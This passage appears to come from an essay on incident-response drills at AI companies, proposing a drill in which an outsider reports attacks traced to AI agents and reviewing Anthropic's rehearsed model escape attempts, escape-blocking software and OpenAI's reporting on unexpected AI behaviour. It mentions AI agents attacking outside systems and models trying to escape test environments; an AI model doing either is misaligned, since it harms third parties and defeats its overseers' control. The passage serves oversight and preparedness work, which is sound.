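A drill for this would start outside the company. A facilitator playing a stranger would email the public security address to say that somebody was attacking her systems, and would include a few times and network addresses. The organisers would already have planted matching entries in the records of a practice run. They would measure how long the staff took to connect the message with the run, find the researchers responsible, stop the agents and call the stranger back. An exercise that begins with the company's own monitor would leave out this route.

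### Drills that the companies have promised or held

The companies' public commitments so far concern software more than people. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have a model try to escape its test environment before the real evaluation begins, under close human supervision and without internet access. This rehearsal is sensible, but it mainly tests whether the environment can contain the model. Anthropic has also built software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic does not say in its post whether that person has practised responding.

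In 2024, OpenAI joined the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected AI behaviour, as Soni notes. If each report gave the times of the flag, the first human review and the shutdown, outsiders could see whether responses were getting faster. Neither company appears to have promised a regular drill in which reviewers, research teams and outside contacts handle a planted flag together, though both may run exercises they do not publicise.
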